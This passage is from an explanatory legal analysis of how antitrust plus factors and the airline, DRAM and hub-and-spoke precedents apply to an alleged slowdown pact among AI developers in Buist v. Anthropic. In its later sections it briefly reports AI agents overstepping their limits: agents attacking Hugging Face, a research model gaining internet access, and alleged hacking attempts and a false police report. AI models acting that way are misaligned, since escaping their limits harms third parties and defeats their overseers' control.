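Parallel conduct and plus factors are circumstantial evidence, from which a judge or jury has to infer an agreement. Direct evidence proves an agreement without an inference. Posner says it would usually be an employee's admission that officials of the companies had met and explicitly agreed to raise prices. A recording of the meeting would also be direct evidence. With such evidence, the judge does not have to ask whether the conduct could have an innocent explanation. The jury decides whether to believe the witness, and if it does, the plaintiff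 has proved the agreement. Prosecutors encourage such witnesses through amnesty programs, which can spare a conspirator who confesses from criminal penalties.

Even an incriminating email may not be direct evidence of an agreement. The text-message customers based their case on an email in which Adrian Hurditch, a T-Mobile executive, called his company's latest price increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". He had also asked the colleague who received it to delete several other emails. But Hurditch was not a senior executive, and the customers had no evidence that he had ever communicated with anyone at another carrier. In an earlier email, he wrote that the "other guys" were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow". Posner reasoned that he would not have written this if he had thought T-Mobile had promised to follow. The word "colusive" could also have referred to tacit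 collusion, which is lawful. Hurditch had a plausible reason for wanting the other emails deleted too, since he had been insulting his bosses.

A plaintiff would face the same difficulty if an AI researcher wrote in a message that "the labs are colluding to slow down." The message would be much stronger evidence if the researcher had been on a call with the other developers and described what they promised.

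### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The logic of plus factors is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a judge starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that several developers agreed to raise their prices, so the odds are 1 to 4. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if they agreed ÷ chance of it if they did not)

If the evidence is three times as likely under an agreement as without one, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. That is a large increase, but to win at trial the plaintiff must pass 50 percent, which would take evidence more than four times as likely under an agreement. If the evidence is equally likely with or without an agreement, the probability stays at 20 percent, no matter how shocking the evidence sounds or how much of it there is.

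Courts do not compute this formula, and nobody has reliable figures for it, but it shows why some evidence that looks bad for the defendants does little to prove an agreement. The second probability in the formula, that of seeing the evidence without an agreement, has to allow for interdependence as well as ordinary competition. High prices in the face of falling costs are good evidence that firms are not competing hard, but much weaker evidence of an agreement, because interdependent firms also keep prices high.

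It also shows that calling evidence "consistent with" independent conduct is ambiguous. Suppose that 60 percent of conspiring firms and 20 percent of innocent firms do something. That conduct is consistent with innocence, but it is three times as likely under an agreement, so a judge who gives it no weight has made a mistake.

Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, accuses federal courts of increasingly making a similar mistake by taking each piece of circumstantial evidence separately, finding that it could not prove a conspiracy alone, and then giving it no weight. Several weak pieces of evidence can together make an agreement likely. If the probability of an agreement starts at 20 percent, one piece of evidence that is twice as likely with an agreement as without one raises it to only 33 percent. Three such pieces raise it to 67 percent, provided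 that each adds something new. Three employees' notes about the same dinner are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The Supreme Court made the same point in Continental Ore v. Union Carbide (1962), when it told juries to look at "the whole picture".

In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, corrected an error of this kind in a suit by Flextronics, a buyer of electronic components called inductors. The trial judge had focused on the sellers' attendance at trade-association meetings instead of considering the complaint as a whole. Flextronics had also alleged that one seller, TDK, knew the prices and pricing strategy of another, Panasonic, and never bid below it. The ruling is not binding precedent, according to *Recent Ninth Circuit decision illustrates what it takes to satisfy the Twombly pleading standard*, a commentary by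 Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

Leslie's argument does not help a plaintiff, though, if each fact is equally likely with or without an agreement. Even ten such facts together are no evidence of one. So a court that rejects the combined evidence has to explain why each fact has no probative value, and it isn't enough to say that each is insufficient on its own.

### The main plus factors

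**Motive.** Every company would like higher prices, so a shared wish for them hardly distinguishes companies that agree from companies that don't. Judge Carlos Bea rejected an argument from motive in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), a case about guitars. Guitar Center, with nearly a third of US retail sales, pressed five manufacturers to set minimum prices at which shops could advertise their instruments, and all five did. Customers claimed the manufacturers had also agreed with each other. Bea thought a common motive to raise prices showed only that the market was interdependent. Each manufacturer also had its own reason to do as Guitar Center asked, because it wanted to keep an important customer. Judge Harry Pregerson dissented because he thought the customers had alleged enough.

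**Acts against self-interest unless rivals join** were the strongest evidence of agreement in *Interstate Circuit*, the case about the Texas cinema manager's letter. But an act that is profitable only if rivals join can still be lawful, because a firm may expect them to join without any agreement. Posner made this point in answer to the claim that no carrier would have dared to raise its price without an agreement. He added that a firm can gain from raising its price even if it loses customers. For example, a seller that doubles its price and keeps two-thirds of its customers takes in a third more money.

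The factor is therefore most probative when a company would suffer badly if it acted first and nobody followed. A developer risks little by raising a published price, since it can reverse the increase within days. Holding back a finished model for six months is far riskier, because a rival may use the time to take customers who never return. A long delay that the developer had no reason of its own to make should count for more than a price increase.

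**Opportunity to conspire.** Competitors often meet, and most do not fix prices when they do. Souter wrote in *Twombly* that Adam Smith's pinmaker should not have to hire lawyers just because he belonged to a guild and charged the same price as another member. The guitar customers had stronger evidence of opportunity than most plaintiffs. The FTC had accused the manufacturers' trade association of running meetings at which competing retailers discussed minimum advertised prices, and the association had settled without admitting anything. The trial judge let the customers investigate who attended the meetings and what the attendees said, and the customers questioned eight witnesses under oath. Bea pointed out that they still could not say who had agreed to what.

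AI developers meet at conferences, at government briefings and in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. A plaintiff would need to show more than attendance. It would help to show that senior people with power over prices or releases met privately, and that the developers changed their conduct soon afterwards.

**Exchange of private assurances.** Private promises between competitors are the most probative plus factor, and a clear enough exchange of promises is direct evidence of agreement. A plaintiff may have only a trace of such an exchange, such as a rival's confidential plans in a company's files. Kovacic and colleagues suggest asking why the rival would have revealed them, since a seller gains nothing by telling a competitor its prices or spare capacity unless it expects something in return. Defendants usually say that a customer passed the information on. Kovacic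 and colleagues are skeptical, because a buyer rarely gains by telling a losing bidder what the winner offered. They may be too skeptical, since a buyer might well quote one seller's low bid to get a lower one from another.

The most troubling evidence in the text-messaging case was of this kind. An AT&T executive had told the president of the trade association that "we all try not to surprise each other" and that companies about to do something major tended to give the group a "heads up". Posner discounted this evidence because the price increases did not come soon after the meetings, and nobody knew what information the companies had exchanged. He also remarked that the plaintiffs had wasted space on Hurditch's emails. The case might have been closer if they had paid more attention to the AT&T evidence.

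**Abrupt, unexplained change.** A footnote in *Twombly* gives an example that both sides accepted as enough for a complaint: several competitors make complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structures at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. Complexity matters because firms can easily copy one number by watching each other, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same complicated scheme in the same week. Timing matters too. The guitar manufacturers adopted their policies over several years, roughly as one would expect if they were copying each other or giving in to Guitar Center one by one.

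**Market structure.** An agreement is easier to reach and police among four firms than among forty. But as Posner noted, four firms can also more easily follow a leader without any agreement. A concentrated market therefore makes high prices more likely, but it is weak evidence that an agreement caused them. Market structure is more useful for rejecting implausible claims, such as an alleged cartel among many small sellers.

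Evidence that market conditions make silent coordination hard can also help a plaintiff, because if the firms' conduct stays uniform anyway, an agreement is a better explanation. Kovacic and colleagues give the example of vitamin A500, which only Roche and BASF made in the 1990s. In theory, silent coordination should be easiest with two sellers, but Roche and BASF needed an explicit agreement, apparently because industrial buyers invited competing bids and fought price increases. Companies that buy AI models under large negotiated contracts can bargain in the same way, unlike people with monthly subscriptions.

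### Ranking the factors

Courts rarely say which plus factors matter most, or how many a plaintiff needs. Kovacic and colleagues propose ranking them by strength, which is the ratio used in the odds formula. It divides the likelihood of the evidence under explicit collusion by its likelihood without explicit collusion. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose that 15 percent of cartels tell their sales staff to put high prices ahead of market share, but only one innocent firm in a thousand does. The strength of this evidence is 150, and it raises the probability of a cartel from 25 percent to 98 percent. Stable market shares are much weaker evidence. If two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of innocent industries have them, the strength is 3.3, and the same starting probability rises to only 53 percent.

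They call the strongest evidence "super plus factors", and list seven:

- Firms restrict production while prices and profits are high or rising.
- Market shares, or each firm's hold on its customers or regions, stay stable in such a period even though the firms have spare capacity.
- A reliable statistical model, built on data from a period without collusion, cannot explain the prices.
- A firm knows details of a rival's sales, production or stocks that the rival would have no reason of its own to reveal.
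- Firms transfer resources to each other without a productive purpose.
- Where products are nearly identical, several firms switch their sales staff from chasing market share to keeping prices up.
- Several firms jointly behave like a dominant firm, for example by cutting off a small rival's supplies, when none is large enough to do this alone.

They also sort weaker factors by how many a court would need. Starting from even odds, one factor of strength 10 raises the probability of collusion above 90 percent, their rough stand-in for the criminal standard. Passing 90 percent with weaker factors takes two of strength 4, three of strength 3, or four of strength 2, if each is independent of the others. These counts depend heavily on the even starting odds. From the 20 percent start used earlier, a plaintiff would need a combined strength of 36 to reach 90 percent.

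The ranking is a clear improvement on an unsorted list, but it is hard to apply. The ratios cannot be calculated from records of past cartels, because those records cover only cartels that were caught and include no innocent firms for comparison. The ratios also vary by industry. For example, machines that make linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, run at one speed day and night, so producers' shares of output stay fixed even without collusion.

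Several of the seven factors fit AI poorly. The market has probably changed too fast to provide a reliable period for comparison, and frontier models are not identical products. The factor about transfers could apply, since some developers buy compute from companies that compete with them. Developers need compute, so buying it from a rival doesn't by itself prove an agreement, but paying that rival twice the market rate would be suspicious.

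### A case about holding back supply

The closest precedent for a slowdown among developers may be a case about DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung had about half the world market, and Micron and SK Hynix had most of the rest. Before 2016 the three competed to expand, which led to oversupply and falling prices. According to the complaint, as summarized in Midpage's *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics*, Samsung began to restrict supply in late 2015 and did so again in the third quarter of 2016. Micron and SK Hynix cut investment and production shortly afterwards. Supply grew more slowly than demand until the end of 2017, and prices rose.

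In *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint brought by buyers. Samsung and Hynix had pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. The court accepted that this history supported the buyers' theory, but found that the allegations as a whole did "not suggest anything more than conscious parallelism" (quoted in Morrison & Foerster's *This Week at the Ninth*).

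This is hard to reconcile with the first super plus factor, restricting production while prices are rising. Kovacic and colleagues say that cuts in a slump are weaker evidence, and Samsung began its cuts in one, but the restraint continued after prices recovered. They reason that a firm acting alone would not pass up the chance to sell more at a high price. That is less convincing for a company with half the market. If Samsung makes more chips, it lowers the price of all the chips it already sells, so it may do better by holding back even if no other firm does. Micron and SK Hynix had less to gain from holding back alone, though each might have feared that expanding would start another price war. The court was probably right that the facts did not point clearly to an agreement, but the plaintiffs did not have to meet that standard at the complaint stage.

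The decision means that one developer can slow down, and others can follow, without making an agreement plausible. The ruling would help developers less if their restraint were hard to explain as following a leader. Chipmakers can watch each other's factories and investment plans, but training runs are harder to observe. If a developer stops a run just after a rival does, a court may wonder how it knew the rival had stopped.

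### Applying the factors to developers

The table applies each factor to three kinds of parallel conduct. All the facts are invented. Each cell pairs a fact that would help a plaintiff with one that would help the developers.

| Plus factor | Parallel price rises | Tighter usage limits | Delayed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Suspicious: each wants wider margins. Innocent: a compute shortage has raised each one's costs. | Suspicious: each wants to push subscribers onto dearer plans. Innocent: each needs its scarce compute for large customers. | Suspicious: each wants to earn more from its current model first. Innocent: each fears liability for an unsafe one. |
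| Acts against self-interest unless rivals join | Suspicious: a developer with idle chips and price-sensitive customers raises its price for a year. Innocent: it can drop the increase if nobody follows. | Suspicious: a developer with spare compute turns paying users away. Innocent: its data centers are full at busy hours. | Suspicious: a developer holds back a finished, tested model while rivals catch up. Innocent: its own tests found a serious flaw. |
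| Opportunity to conspire | Suspicious: the heads of sales met alone a week earlier. Innocent: they attend the same trade fair every year. | Suspicious: the staff who set the limits held a private call. Innocent: a cloud company had briefed all its customers on a shortage. | Suspicious: the chief executives dined together just before. Innocent: a government agency had called them in about a security threat. |
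| Private assurances | Suspicious: one developer's files contain a rival's unannounced price. Innocent: a customer disclosed it while bargaining. | Suspicious: a rival wrote, "We'll cap ours if you cap yours." Innocent: engineers warned each other about an outage. | Suspicious: executives told each other their launch dates. Innocent: security staff described an attack and nothing else. |
| Abrupt change | Suspicious: all adopt the same complicated price list in one week. Innocent: their common chip supplier raised its prices that week. | Suspicious: all impose the same weekly cap on the same day. Innocent: a fire closed a data center they share. | Suspicious: all postpone by six months without giving a reason. Innocent: a new law requires six months of testing. |
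| Market structure | Suspicious: four sellers keep prices up against buyers who bargain hard. Innocent: four sellers can follow each other's public prices. | Suspicious: the limits match although spare capacity differs widely. Innocent: all depend on the same few chip suppliers. | Suspicious: nobody breaks ranks although progress is secret. Innocent: all sell to customers who demand the same safety checks. |

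Many of these innocent explanations involve outside events that affect every developer at once, and a plaintiff can check them against what the developers did. A compute shortage should hit the developers with the fewest chips hardest, so it would be odd if the one with the most chips tightened its limits just as much. A law that requires 90 days of testing explains a delay of 90 days, but not one of 180. After a security scare, developers would probably finish their repairs at different times, so identical release dates would need another explanation.

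A common cause can also fail to explain how long parallel conduct lasts. Suppose a shortage ends in March, but all four developers keep their limits until September. The shortage no longer explains the limits, which strengthens a plaintiff's case. The delay still doesn't prove an agreement, because each developer may have noticed that few customers left over the limits and that no rival had lifted its own.

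## Public calls to slow down as evidence: Buist v. Anthropic

Unlike most Section 1 plaintiffs, who allege a secret agreement, the four subscribers in Buist v. Anthropic allege a public one. They rely mainly on what executives and staff at the leading developers said between July and September 2026 about the need to slow down.

### From the July statement to the September replies

Anthropic had favored a conditional slowdown since at least June 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the arrangement could be enforced.

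In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes allegations by California's attorney general that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI later asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law, WIRED reported before the subscribers sued.

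On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

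1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei admitted that some useful forms of the second step "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

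Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" before Congress passed any law or exempted the developers from antitrust rules. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates that remark to two days after the essay. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

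### What the subscribers claim

The subscribers sued on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-10693). They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services.

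The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement among the four companies to improve their competing products more slowly than they otherwise would. They argue that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Stan reports that they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals agree on collective restraint instead of each being accountable for its own conduct. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among for-profit companies control its safety.

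Every factual source in the complaint is a press report or a public statement by a named executive. The complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, writing that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The case is at an early stage. A ruling on whether the alleged agreement is plausible will probably not come before 2027, because a defendant in federal court that waives formal service has 60 days to respond to a complaint, and judges often take months to decide a motion to dismiss.

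Arbitration may come up first, because a company can lose its right to arbitrate by litigating in court for too long. OpenAI's consumer terms have for years required most American users to arbitrate disputes individually unless they opt out soon after signing up. Google's general terms have sent disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California. In American Express v. Italian Colors (2013), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court enforced a ban on class proceedings even though a merchant could recover at most $38,549 after trebling and might have had to spend more than $1 million on an expert. A subscriber paying $20 a month would have even less reason to bring a claim alone.

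An arbitration clause might not end the case, though. Because conspirators are jointly liable, a ChatGPT subscriber who has to arbitrate against OpenAI could try to sue the other three in court for the same loss. Those three would probably try to rely on OpenAI's clause, but courts let companies outside a contract do that only in some circumstances.

### Whether the replies were an acceptance

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the public replies as acceptance. Their best precedent is *Interstate Circuit*, where the Supreme Court found an agreement among film distributors who had all received the same letter and then did what it proposed. Amodei's essay was also an invitation to joint action, and each developer knew the others had seen it. The July signatories had acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers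 time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he thought a developer that slowed down alone might lose that advantage.

But the film distributors did more than praise the letter, and the Court inferred their agreement largely from their conduct. When the subscribers sued, six days after the essay, they had no comparable pattern of conduct to cite. Public praise is weaker evidence of agreement, because an executive can sincerely think that the whole industry should slow down and still plan to release the next model as soon as it is ready. The *Monsanto* definition requires a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and "I agree with Dario" is not obviously a commitment to do anything.

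The wording of the offer also helps the defendants. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, so a rival who endorsed his proposal as written endorsed that condition too. Such an endorsement most naturally means that the rival would coordinate on those matters if the government allowed it.

The plaintiffs can answer that Altman dropped the condition. This is the best fact in their complaint, but it is ambiguous. Altman had just welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and the "work of providing this confidence" could mean letting in outside evaluators, which OpenAI could do alone. It could also mean agreeing on safety tests without any limit on speed.

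Lehane's confirmation matters more than the public praise because it shows that three of the companies had a private channel before the essay appeared. But it mainly shows that they had an opportunity to agree. Three developers could spend several weeks discussing how agents escape from test environments without discussing when to release a model. The plaintiffs would want discovery to learn what was discussed, but under *Twombly* they must first plead facts that make an agreement plausible.

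The evidence against SpaceXAI is even weaker. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies working with OpenAI, so the claim against SpaceXAI depends much more on Musk's reply. Anthropic buys compute from Musk's SpaceX, which gives the two companies a reason to talk, but a supply contract isn't evidence of an agreement to slow down. A judge could reasonably dismiss the claim against SpaceXAI while letting the claim against the others proceed.

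The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. They say that asking about a waiver shows the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The first inference is weak because a company that wants to stay within the law would ask the same question as one that plans to break it. Going ahead without a waiver would be real evidence of intent, but only if the companies went ahead with a slowdown.

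### Whether the terms were definite enough

The Buist plaintiffs can name the executives and give the date, which the subscribers in *Twombly* could not, but they cannot easily say what the executives agreed to do.

Amodei proposed limits on the rate of unchecked progress, but his three steps did not set one. He did not say how to measure progress, which models the limits would cover or when they would begin. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress would still seem fast. If a developer released a much better model in October, it would be hard to say whether the developer had broken such an agreement. Anybody who knew the facts could identify a cheater under either of the two hypothetical pause agreements described earlier, the compute cap and the joint delay.

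The plaintiffs' best reply is that Section 1 does not require an agreement to have complete terms. If four sellers promise each other to raise their prices substantially by spring, and each decides by how much, they have made an agreement. By the same reasoning, four developers that promise each other to improve their models more slowly have made an agreement, even if each decides how much more slowly. The developers could also have settled the details in private, and nobody would expect a public essay to include them.

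That reply works only if there was a promise. An agreement can have vague terms, but vagueness makes the agreement harder to infer from public statements, because a statement with no definite content is more likely to be an opinion. This problem seems more serious for the plaintiffs than the problem of acceptance. Their case would be much stronger if they could allege even one concrete term, such as a limit on the size of the next training run or the earliest month in which anyone would release a model.

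### Whether subscribers have lost anything yet

The plaintiffs filed suit less than a week after the alleged acceptance. Even if the four companies had agreed on September 12 to slow down, their subscribers would have been using much the same models on September 18.

Customers suffer an antitrust injury when they get a worse product for the same price because rivals stopped trying to outdo each other. The difficulty is showing that this harm has occurred and how large it is.

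Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and the next model would be worth $5 a month more to them at the same price. If an agreement delays that model by a month and a half, the subscriber loses about $7.50 in value, or $22.50 after trebling. For 10 million such subscribers, the total would be $225 million. These numbers are invented, and a court would need evidence of when the model would otherwise have come out, how much better it would have been, and what the company would have charged for it. If the developer would have offered the new model only in a more expensive plan, the loss could be zero.

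Defendants would say that this is speculation about products that do not exist. A frontier model's release date depends on whether a long experiment works, so nobody can be sure when the model would have come out without an agreement. They would add that customers generally pay for the current service, with no promise that it will improve at a particular rate.

The plaintiffs have a stronger case for an injunction than for damages, because the Clayton Act lets a private party seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage" before it has overpaid. They still have to show that the threat is real and fairly immediate, which depends on whether the companies agreed to anything that would slow their products. Such a delay would be an obvious threat, but an injunction would have nothing to stop if the companies only agreed in public that safety needs more time.

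### What courts did with public signals from airlines

Judges have previously had to decide whether executives made an agreement through public statements. Two airline cases are especially useful because one went much further than the other.

In the first, passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. The four airlines carried about 80 percent of domestic traffic, and their executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline" on earnings calls and at industry conferences. In 2016, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington refused to dismiss the complaint. American and Southwest then settled for a combined $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023, the judge denied summary judgment to Delta and United, holding that a jury could reasonably infer a conspiracy from the evidence as a whole.

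Of the two cases, this one helps the Buist plaintiffs more. It concerned a restriction on output, which is what they allege, and public statements were an important part of the evidence. Some of the developers' statements are more explicit than the airlines'. Amodei directly called for coordination among competitors, whereas an airline executive who praises discipline may only be reassuring investors that the company won't waste money on empty seats.

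But the airline passengers could connect the public statements to years of conduct. They alleged that airlines that used to compete for market share by adding seats had held back growth even when demand recovered, and they supported this with data on flights and fares. The Buist plaintiffs could point to clearer public statements but almost no conduct, so the airline passengers had the stronger case.

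The second case was about airline fees for a first checked bag. On an earnings call in October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told an analyst that his airline was able to charge the fee but did not want to while Delta, its main rival in Atlanta, had no such fee. He said AirTran would strongly consider it if Delta went first. About two weeks later Delta announced a $15 fee, and a week after that AirTran announced the same fee with the same starting date.

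That looks very much like an offer and an acceptance, and the trial judge let the passengers' claim past the complaint stage. But they lost at summary judgment, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the ruling. Delta had its own reasons to charge the fee. It had just merged with Northwest, which already charged one, and the combined airline needed a single policy. Several other large airlines were also charging for the first bag, and Delta's staff had calculated that the fee would bring in a lot of money. AirTran could simply follow Delta, as AirTran's chief executive had said it would.

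The Buist complaint would be much harder to dismiss if the developers had done what the two airlines did. For example, it might reach discovery if Amodei had said that Anthropic would postpone a particular model for three months if OpenAI did, OpenAI had announced a three-month postponement, and Anthropic had matched it a week later. To win after discovery, the subscribers would also have to overcome evidence that the developers had independent reasons to postpone their models. The Hugging Face attack gave every developer a much more urgent reason than Delta's merger gave Delta.

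### Asking the government to act

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects part of what the developers said. Under this doctrine, people are not liable under antitrust law for asking the government to do something, even if they ask together and hope to hurt their competitors. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign, partly through supposedly independent groups, for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), the Court extended this protection to efforts to persuade executive officials.

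The Court reasoned mainly that officials need to hear what people want, including people with a financial interest in the outcome, and that courts should not lightly assume Congress restricted the right to petition. There is an exception for shams, in which someone uses the process itself to harm a competitor, for example by filing baseless objections just to delay a rival's permit.

The July statement's call for government support, OpenAI's questions to Congress, and Amodei's request for a waiver are the sort of thing the doctrine protects. The developers could even jointly draft and lobby for a bill requiring all of them to pause. If Congress passed it, subscribers could not recover damages for the longer wait for better models, because the law would have caused the delay.

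The protection does not cover a private restraint that competitors adopt while petitioning the government. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay. The city passed the legislation they wanted, but the Supreme Court still found their boycott illegal because they had cut off the supply of their own services to obtain it. Developers who jointly stopped training until Congress regulated AI would be in much the same position. The protection would cover their letters to Congress but not their agreement to stop.

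The doctrine also does not cover efforts to persuade a private body. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the Court refused to treat the association as a legislature. Developers who limited each other's progress through a private standards body could not claim immunity merely because they hoped governments would later adopt the standard.

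The Buist plaintiffs try to avoid the doctrine by saying that they do not object to requests for regulation or an exemption. They still want to use such a request as evidence, and they may be able to. In a footnote in *Pennington*, the Court said that a judge may admit evidence of protected petitioning if it helps show the purpose and character of other conduct and is not too prejudicial. A jury might therefore hear that Amodei asked for a waiver, but it could not hold Anthropic liable for asking, and it would need other evidence that the companies had agreed on a restraint.

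### What the later pauses prove

Two of the defendants did slow down after the subscribers sued, and the subscribers could ask the court for permission to add these events to their complaint.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a report it published in November, OpenAI explained that one of its research models had gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier training without live internet access. The timing looks suspicious at first, because the pause began eight days after Amodei's essay and two days after the lawsuit, but a company whose model gets out of its test environment has an obvious reason to stop and fix the environment, whatever its rivals are doing.

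OpenAI had also announced on August 18, almost a month before the essay, that it would pause some of its training for two weeks. That makes it harder to argue that only an agreement reached on September 12 could have led it to pause again. The plaintiffs might reply that both pauses came after the coordination began to take shape in July, as they allege. They would then need evidence other than the pauses to show what the companies had agreed by August.

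Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to a particular event. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

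A plaintiff could present this delay as Anthropic carrying out its side of a bargain. Anthropic faced no emergency, was giving up time while competitors moved quickly, and was doing roughly what its chief executive had urged the whole industry to do. The delay might count as a plus factor, as an act that would be against Anthropic's self-interest unless its rivals also delayed.

The more natural explanation is that Amodei meant what he wrote in September. A chief executive who publicly says that development is too fast has a reason to slow his own company without any agreement. If anything, his decision weakens the plaintiffs' premise that competition makes it too costly for a developer to slow down alone. The delay would be more suspicious if OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had also moved their next training runs to January without giving a reason.

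By then, the developers had a legal reason for caution as well. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation and court orders about how OpenAI tests its models. That month, four nonprofit groups prepared a case against the four Buist defendants and Meta under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These cases would help explain similar caution at all the companies from November onward, but not anything they did in September.

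Anthropic's delay may not have harmed subscribers much either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Subscribers might wait longer than that for a better chatbot, since the estimate covers dangerous capabilities rather than useful features. But if their wait was similarly short, damages would be small even if the plaintiffs could prove an agreement.

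To connect the delay to an agreement, the plaintiffs would need evidence of communications between the companies before November 30. Their case would be stronger if OpenAI's or Google's files contained Anthropic's January date before Amodei announced it, particularly if the same files showed a rival changing its own schedule in return.

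## Agreements through a go-between, and exchanges of information

Developers could coordinate through a go-between without speaking to each other. They buy chips from the same suppliers and may use the same outside evaluators, and a supplier or evaluator could pass promises or confidential information from one developer to another. Section 1 applies to an agreement made this way just as it does to one made directly.

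In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors arrange an agreement through a common partner. The partner is the hub, its separate dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, O'Donnell's cinema chain was the hub, and the understanding among the eight film distributors was the rim.

### Why courts require a rim

The image comes from a fraud case, Kotteakos v. United States (1946). A broker named Simon Brown had helped many people get government-backed loans with false applications. Most of the borrowers had no connection with each other, like spokes without a rim, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not treat them as one conspiracy just because they had all used Brown.

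In antitrust, the rim also affects which test applies. The rim is an agreement among competitors, which is illegal outright if it fixes prices. If a plaintiff can show only separate agreements with the hub, those agreements are vertical, and courts judge them under the rule of reason.

Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000) shows what kind of evidence can prove a rim. Toys "R" Us marked up toys by about 30 percent and was losing customers to warehouse clubs such as Costco, which marked them up by about 9 percent. It persuaded at least ten manufacturers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to stop selling the clubs toys that shoppers could easily compare with its own. The manufacturers didn't want to give up a fast-growing outlet, and would do so only if their rivals did too. Toys "R" Us carried assurances from one to another that they would, and later passed on complaints about cheating. Mattel's sales to the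 clubs fell from over $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with each other.

In the Apple e-books case, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2015, Apple was the hub, and its contract with each publisher made the rim, an agreement among the publishers, necessary. Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which the big publishers thought was too low. Apple, which was about to launch the iPad, offered them all the same terms. Publishers would set the retail price themselves, usually up to $12.99 or $14.99, and Apple would keep 30 percent. But if another store sold a book for less, the publisher had to match that price in Apple's store. A publisher that signed would therefore lose money unless it also made Amazon give up control of prices, and none of them was strong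 enough to do that alone.

Apple kept each publisher informed about how many others were joining. Five signed within days, after their chief executives called each other dozens of times. Together they forced the change on Amazon. The court held Apple liable by two votes to one, and Apple paid $450 million. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought a newcomer challenging a dominant seller should be judged under the rule of reason.

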